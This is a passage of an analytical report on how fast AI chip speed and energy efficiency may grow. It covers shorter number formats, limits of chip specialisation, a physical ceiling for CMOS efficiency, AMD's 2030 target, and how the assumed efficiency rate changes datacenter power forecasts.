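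Developers who haven't yet moved to FP4 still have more to gain. To track its own progress, AMD estimates how AI arithmetic divides between formats. (BF16 is a 16-bit format with the range of FP32.)

| Share of operations in 2026 | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 32% | 3% |
| Inference | 15% | 45% | 40% |

The estimates here are extrapolations and engineering judgement. If each halving of the number of bits per value doubles a chip's speed, moving everything to FP4 would give a one-time speedup in arithmetic of 3.3 times for training and 1.9 times for inference.

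### Diminishing returns to specialisation

Much of the past improvement came from designing chips for one kind of work. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) tried to measure how much this specialization contributes. They collected data sheets for over 2,600 CPUs and GPUs and estimated how much faster a chip should be from its transistors alone. They call the remaining gain the "chip specialization return".

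Bitcoin mining chips are a clear example of speed gains that came mostly from transistors rather than design. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, their speed per square millimetre rose 510-fold. Better and more numerous transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so design contributed a factor of only 1.7. Mining repeats one fixed calculation, so once designers had found a good circuit there was little left to improve. For the best video-decoding chips, the design factor fell below 1, meaning that they improved less than would be expected from their transistors alone.

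Fuchs and Wentzlaff then projected how much each type of chip could still improve before transistors stopped improving, which they expected at 5 nm. For neural networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can rearrange, they expected speed to rise a further 2.1 to 3.4 times and efficiency 2.7 to 3.5 times. For graphics on GPUs, they expected efficiency to rise only 1.4 to 1.7 times. In most of the fields they studied, efficiency could improve less than speed. A designer can raise speed by adding parallel units, but has to simplify the circuits to reduce the energy each operation uses.

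AI chips have since done better than that. The B200, a Blackwell chip of the 5 nm generation, does 5.4 times as much FP16 arithmetic per watt as the 2017 V100. The comparison is loose, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff studied neural networks on FPGAs and warned that the field was hard to predict from four years of data. They were also wrong about the size at which transistors would stop shrinking.

The general argument still holds. Matrix multiplication is a fixed calculation, like Bitcoin mining, and tensor cores already perform it with little overhead. Future AI models might need different operations, which would give designers new circuits to optimise but might make some existing circuits useless.

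### What the gains multiply to

The next table combines these sources into three rough scenarios for energy efficiency after ten years. All the factors are judgements based on the figures above.

| Source of gain | Cautious | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Chip design, memory and packaging | 1.5 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Slower clocks on more silicon | 1 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
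| **Total in one number format** | **3.8** | **10** | **21** |
| Growth per year | 14% | 26% | 35% |
| Shorter formats | 1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| **Total with shorter formats** | **3.8** | **21** | **68** |
| Growth per year | 14% | 35% | 52% |

The optimistic factor for design is based on FP8 efficiency, which rose 2.7-fold in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. If the newer manufacturing process improved efficiency as much as TSMC promises A14 will, design contributed a factor of 1.9, which would compound to 4.8 over ten years. The cautious factor is based on FP16 efficiency, which fell in the two latest steps.

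The factor for slower clocks accounts for the energy saved when a chip uses more silicon to do the same work at a lower speed and voltage. NVIDIA's low-power version of the H100 was about 30 percent more efficient than the main version on real applications. Chipmakers have mostly done the opposite, raising power to get more speed from each die.

Efficiency growth reaches 50 percent a year only in the optimistic case, and only if a complete switch of training to FP4 is counted. In the middle case, efficiency grows 26 percent a year within a single number format, close to NVIDIA's record since 2017, and 35 percent with some gains from shorter formats. A usable 2-bit format would raise the optimistic case to about 63 percent, so 50 percent is possible, but only if several things go well together.

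Growth of 50 percent a year would be easier to sustain in speed than in energy efficiency, because chips can also gain speed by using more power. In the middle case, a 58-fold gain in speed would take 2.8 times as much power per chip with shorter formats and 5.6 times as much without them. Power per chip rose by more than either amount over the past decade.

### The physical ceiling

Physics also sets a limit, though probably not within ten years. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest efficiency that chips of the present kind could reach. CMOS, the technology in their title, is the standard way of building digital circuits from pairs of transistors. Their model considers three ways in which a chip loses energy:

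1. **Switching transistors.** By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit must release a few times 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at room temperature. Reliable switching needs at least ten times as much. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each operation. Practical designs may need up to 3,000 switches.
2. **Charging wires.** Each signal charges a wire, and the chip loses that energy when the wire discharges. The loss depends on the wire's length and on the square of the voltage.
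3. **Leakage.** Ho and colleagues leave this out of the final calculation because modern transistors, whose gates wrap around a raised fin of silicon, leak very little. They calculate that 80 billion older transistors would leak 520 watts, and 80 billion modern ones about 0.01 watts.

The remaining two losses give:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

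| Quantity | Range for an ideal future chip |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, the two losses are almost equal, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. They assume an FP16 operation needs 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

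They read this as a 50 percent chance that progress will end before a 207-fold gain. One standard deviation of uncertainty is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

| Headroom above the H100 | Years to use it up at 50% | Years at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 41-fold (one standard deviation lower) | 9 | 13 |
| 207-fold | 13 | 18 |
| 1,040-fold (one standard deviation higher) | 17 | 24 |

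Counting from the H100's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the central estimate of the ceiling in about 2035 if it grew 50 percent a year, and in about 2040 at 34 percent. Chips have fallen behind both schedules. The B300 is 1.45 times as efficient as the H100 in FP16, which leaves room for about a 140-fold improvement. Another decade of 50 percent annual growth would bring efficiency to 40 percent of the estimated ceiling. If the estimates follow a roughly bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 30 percent chance that the ceiling is too low to allow that growth.

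The central estimate is probably too generous for a complete chip. Its wire lengths come from the arithmetic unit alone, so it leaves out the energy used to read memory, which is already substantial. It also allows for much smaller transistors and lower voltages than the industry expects any time soon. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, which Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, the voltage falls to 0.6 volts, and wire capacitance stays the same. With those figures, the energy needed to charge an average wire would fall by a factor of only 1.7. Any further gain would have to come from charging fewer wires per operation.

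The ceiling, however, applies only to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues exclude analog circuits, optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, and reversible logic, which would recover much of the energy that today's circuits lose as heat. None of these has replaced conventional accelerators, so a forecast for the next ten years shouldn't depend on them.

### A 2022 projection for GPUs

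An earlier forecast predicted that progress would end much sooner. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, modelled peak FP32 speed on ordinary cores. It found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all past growth in speed.

The model extends both trends until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking first, at a process size between 0.7 and 3 nm, with a median date of 2030. Designers can still add cores until about 2033 by using fewer transistors for each. The model predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 TFLOPS.

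Rubin reached 130 TFLOPS in 2026, passing the lower end of that range. Growth from the H100 to Rubin was only 18 percent a year, and all of it came from adding a second die. Each Rubin die reaches 65 TFLOPS, slightly less than the H100 reached four years earlier.

This looks like an early plateau, but the main reason seems to be that NVIDIA chose to use its transistors for tensor cores, which the model leaves out. The figures so far neither confirm nor refute the prediction about transistors. The model also leaves out stacked dies and uses process names as a proxy for transistor size, though gates in a 3 nm process are about 48 nm apart. These flaws make it a poor guide to AI speed. Its account of how miniaturisation ends is more useful, and the 6 percent area saving that TSMC plans for A13 fits it fairly well.

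### AMD's target for 2030

AMD's target, unlike the figures in these studies, is well above 50 percent a year. The company aims to make its AI racks 20 times as energy-efficient in 2030 as in 2024, which requires a gain of 65 percent a year. It says this is almost three times the improvement that the industry's trend from 2018 to 2025 would bring. By AMD's figures, then, the industry's efficiency grew about 38 percent a year over that period, which is also below 50 percent.

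AMD's record gives some reason to take the target seriously. Its previous target was a 30-fold gain between 2020 and 2025 for servers with four accelerators, and the company reports a 38-fold gain, or 107 percent a year. However, AMD measured matrix multiplication performance relative to TDP, and the gain included a 3.9-fold jump in the first year, probably because its chips had just gained matrix units.

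In August, AMD (2026) announced an estimated fourfold gain in energy efficiency since 2024, ahead of the 3.2-fold gain it had scheduled. A year earlier it had been slightly behind schedule, at 1.7-fold instead of 1.9-fold, so the claim depends heavily on the new MI455X. AMD didn't have full measurements of that chip and filled the gaps with modelled data. It expects the final result to be within 5 percent of the estimate. Tom's Hardware's *AMD claims its 2026 rack-scale AI solution is 4X more energy efficient* points out that the estimate is not a benchmark of two racks that customers can buy.

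AMD's measure also differs from peak speed per watt. It combines three kinds of performance and divides the result by the power of the whole rack:

| | Sustained arithmetic speed | Memory bandwidth | Bandwidth between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for training | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Weight for inference | 35% | 50% | 15% |

The final figure gives training and inference equal weight. This is more realistic than peak TFLOPS, but AMD chose the weights itself and changed them in 2026, the same year it reported being ahead of schedule. AMD doesn't say how much the change affected the result.

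Switching to shorter number formats also counts as progress. AMD assumes that between 2024 and 2026 the share of inference arithmetic in BF16 fell from 66 to 15 percent, with most of the rest now in FP8 and FP4. If each halving of the bits doubles the speed, that shift would make a chip's inference arithmetic about 1.7 times as fast, and the corresponding shift in training would add about 18 percent. The effect on the fourfold total is smaller, because arithmetic is only part of the measure. AMD's table also has an empty row for "new" operations, so its projection for 2030 may depend on a format that doesn't exist yet.

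If the fourfold gain holds up, AMD needs another fivefold gain between 2026 and 2030. That works out at 50 percent a year.

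## How the assumed rate changes AI forecasts

After five years, growth of 50 percent a year gives a result 1.8 times as high as growth of 34 percent. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown by that factor in only about seven months. The choice of rate therefore matters most when something else in the forecast is fixed, such as a site's power supply.

The two rates enter a forecast at different points:

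computing capacity = number of chips × speed per chip

power = computing capacity ÷ efficiency

Forecasters need the growth rate of chip speed if they start from the number of chips that factories can make, and the growth rate of energy efficiency if they start from a power supply or want to know how much power a planned computing capacity will need.

### What published forecasts assume

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research by 2027. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected that the world's stock of AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. This combines 65 percent annual growth in the total area of AI chips produced with 35 percent annual growth in speed per unit of area. If speed per unit of area grew 50 percent a year instead, the stock at the end of 2027 would be at most a third larger.

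The 35 percent matches Epoch AI's 2023 rate for FP32 speed per chip. That rate includes any growth in chip size, so it is probably a little high as a rate per unit of area. For efficiency, Dean used Epoch AI's 26 percent.

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* uses 28 percent for efficiency, based on GPUs used for machine learning between 2010 and 2024. It starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained on 16,000 H100s with 27 megawatts of power capacity, and assumes a training run 5,000 times as large in 2030. Chips would be 4 times as efficient by then, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and the run would last 3 times as long. The power needed is then:

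27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = about 6 GW

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which studies the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI on a later forecast, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). It averages Epoch AI's rates of 26 and 40 percent to get 33 percent a year. Its high case adds a doubling from 8-bit training, spread over five years, which raises the rate to 52 percent. Epoch AI summarises the forecast as 4 to 16 GW for the largest training run in 2030.

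| Forecast | Assumed growth per year | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 35% | Speed per unit of chip area |
| Dean | 26% | Chip efficiency, applied to whole sites |
| Epoch AI, 2030 training run | 28% | Chip efficiency, with 8-bit gains added separately |
| EPRI, low case | 33% | Chip efficiency |
| EPRI, high case | 52% | Chip efficiency, including a switch to 8 bits |

None of these forecasters expects 50 percent a year from better chips alone. The 40 percent in EPRI's average comes from only nine widely used chips, and its interval of 30 to 60 percent includes 50. EPRI dates those chips from 2019 in the text but from 2016 under the chart. Only a trend that starts in 2016 would include the jump from tensor cores.

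All the efficiency rates are based on chips. To estimate the power of a whole site, EPRI assumes server and cooling overheads stay in proportion to chip power.

The starting level can matter more than the growth rate. Dean projected computing power equal to 18 million H100s and 15 GW of power for the end of 2025, or about 830 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that AI datacenters had about 30 GW of power capacity in the last quarter of that year, or about 2,000 watts per H100-equivalent.

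Some of the gap may come from older chips or unused capacity. Dean also started from 1,000 watts of site power per H100, while Epoch AI's figure is 1,700 watts. Assuming faster efficiency growth would have lowered Dean's power forecast and increased the error.

### A site with 1 GW

Suppose a site has 1 GW of power for everything, including cooling, and is full of H100s. Pilz and colleagues' formula gives 1,563 watts per chip for xAI's Colossus. At that rate, the site holds about 640,000 H100s. Five years later, the owner replaces all the hardware with the newest available.

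| Annual growth in efficiency | Computing after five years | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2.7 times | 1.7 million |
| 28% | 3.4 times | 2.2 million |
| 34% | 4.3 times | 2.8 million |
| 50% | 7.6 times | 4.9 million |

The first three rates are those already given for NVIDIA's top chips in FP16 and FP8 and for the leading AI supercomputers. An owner who plans for 50 percent and gets 34 percent would have 43 percent less computing than expected, and would need more power to make up the difference.

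### The leading supercomputer in 2030

Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will need 9 GW in June 2030. If that figure rested on their 34 percent growth in efficiency, faster growth of 50 percent from March 2025 would reduce it to about 5 GW:

9 GW × (1.34 / 1.5)^5.25 = 5.0 GW

However, Pilz and colleagues extended the trend in power directly instead of deriving it from efficiency. Their figures are 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second and 300 megawatts for Colossus in March 2025, and 2 × 10²² and 9 GW for 2030. Between those two points, efficiency rises only about 26 percent a year. If we instead start from Colossus and calculate the power needed for the 2030 capacity, we get lower numbers:

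| Annual growth in efficiency | Power needed in June 2030 |
|---|---|
| 26% | 9 GW |
| 34% | 6.5 GW |
| 50% | 3.6 GW |

At 50 percent a year, the projected power is between 3.6 and 5 GW, depending on how one reads the projection. On either reading, raising the assumed rate from 34 to 50 percent cuts the power by 45 percent. A reduction that large could determine whether a single site is practical. Pilz and colleagues consider 2 GW in 2028 feasible but expect severe problems with permits and equipment at 9 GW.

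The calculation holds computing capacity fixed, but developers may not. EPRI warns that a breakthrough in efficiency could lead to faster growth in computing instead of slower growth in power, especially if power is what limits developers. In that case, they would build the 9 GW site anyway and get more computing from it.

### Growth in sales, spending and site power

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Five years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply the computing power sold each quarter by 98, while twofold growth would multiply it by 32, about a third as much. This fairly modest slowdown would change the forecast more than the choice between 34 and 50 percent.

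Higher spending also accounts for most of the growth in computing used to train frontier language models. That computing grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, so each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as the year before.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for computing-equipment power at a single AI datacenter had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3-fold a year. If that continued, the record would rise 64-fold over five years. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

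Dividing one rate by the other gives 43 percent annual growth in efficiency at the largest sites, but this number is unreliable. The doubling times of "seven" and "ten" months could each be off by up to half a month because of rounding, which alone allows anything from 26 to 63 percent. The two records can also belong to different sites.

Forecasts are more uncertain about how much power developers can get than about how fast efficiency will grow. Epoch AI estimates that by 2030 one developer could gather between 2 and 45 GW for a training run spread over several US sites, a more than 20-fold range. Assuming that efficiency grows 50 percent a year, instead of Epoch's 28 percent, would increase the computing from a given power supply 2.6-fold after six years.

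The uncertainty in EPRI's forecast comes more from growth in training computing than from the efficiency rate. The gap between its low and high efficiency rates changes the power needed after five years by a factor of two, while its interval for growth in training computing, 3.6- to 4.9-fold a year, changes it by a factor of 4.7. In a separate projection, EPRI expects all US datacenters to use 380 to 790 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, depending on how many planned projects companies build and how quickly they start using them.

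Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030. The main threats it lists are a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could also speed up progress. It does not include slower chip improvement among them.

Over a single year, the efficiency rate makes even less difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, about 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier. From these forecasts, it estimates that computing will grow roughly fourfold. With 34 percent growth in efficiency, computing would grow 3.4- to 4-fold, and with 50 percent, 3.8- to 4.5-fold.

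### Counting shorter formats twice

Forecasters often multiply hardware growth by algorithmic progress, which is the rate at which developers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations. EPRI cites an estimate that algorithmic progress made training language models about three times as efficient each year over the past decade. A switch to a shorter number format can count toward both factors.

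Suppose a training run takes 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 50 days in 8-bit arithmetic on the same chips. An analyst who rates chips by their fastest number format records this as a doubling in hardware speed, and one who measures algorithms by chip-hours per run records it as a doubling in algorithmic efficiency. A forecaster who multiplies the two gets a fourfold gain, although the run became only twice as fast.

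The extra doubling, spread over five years, adds about 15 percent a year, which would raise EPRI's 52 percent to 75 percent. Measuring algorithmic progress in operations avoids the problem. A run in 8 bits takes about as many operations as one in 16 bits, so the gain from the shorter format appears only in the hardware factor.

A forecaster can also count the gain from shorter number formats twice within the hardware factor. Epoch AI's 28 percent is close to the published FP32 rates, which leave out shorter formats, so adding a doubling for 8-bit training is reasonable. But the 55 percent that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for efficiency includes NVIDIA's move from 32 to 16 bits, so extending that rate into the future already assumes more such switches.

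Epoch AI's 6 GW estimate assumes growth of 28 percent a year and a separate doubling for 8-bit training. Raising the rate to 50 percent and keeping the doubling lowers the estimate to 2 GW. If the 50 percent already includes the switch to 8 bits, the doubling should be removed, which gives 4 GW.

Pilz and colleagues avoided a similar problem by basing their forecast on 16-bit speed. Using each chip's fastest number format would have implied that developers will keep moving to shorter formats, which the researchers saw no basis for predicting.

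### Applying the newest chip's rate to older chips

Growth rates for new chips describe what a buyer can get today, but datacenters also contain chips from earlier years. Dean assumes a chip stays in use for about four years. New purchases also include older models. In the first quarter of 2023, when the H100 was already on sale, buyers spent $0.76 billion of a $3.8 billion total on the older A100, according to Epoch AI.

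The 1 GW site gained 7.6 times the computing at 50 percent because the owner replaced everything at once. Suppose the owner instead renews a quarter of the site's power capacity each year. After five years, the hardware is between zero and three years old, and the gain is the average of four generations:

(1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴ + 1.5⁵) ÷ 4 = 4.6 times

At 34 percent growth, the gain is 2.9 times instead of 4.3. Replacing hardware gradually at 50 percent growth therefore gives this site only slightly more computing than replacing everything at 34 percent.

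The error is smaller for the world's total stock of chips, because sales are growing so fast that the average chip is fairly new. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and chips last four years, the latest year's chips provide 62 percent of all computing power. The stock is then 18 percent less efficient than the newest chips if efficiency grows 34 percent a year, and 25 percent less efficient if it grows 50 percent. If sales growth slows, the stock will age and the gap will widen.

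Dean's forecast seems to allow for this. It gives 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, as its figures for NVIDIA's Rubin chip imply. At that level, the projected 100 million H100-equivalents would need 55 GW, but Dean's total is 62 GW, presumably because many older chips would still be running.
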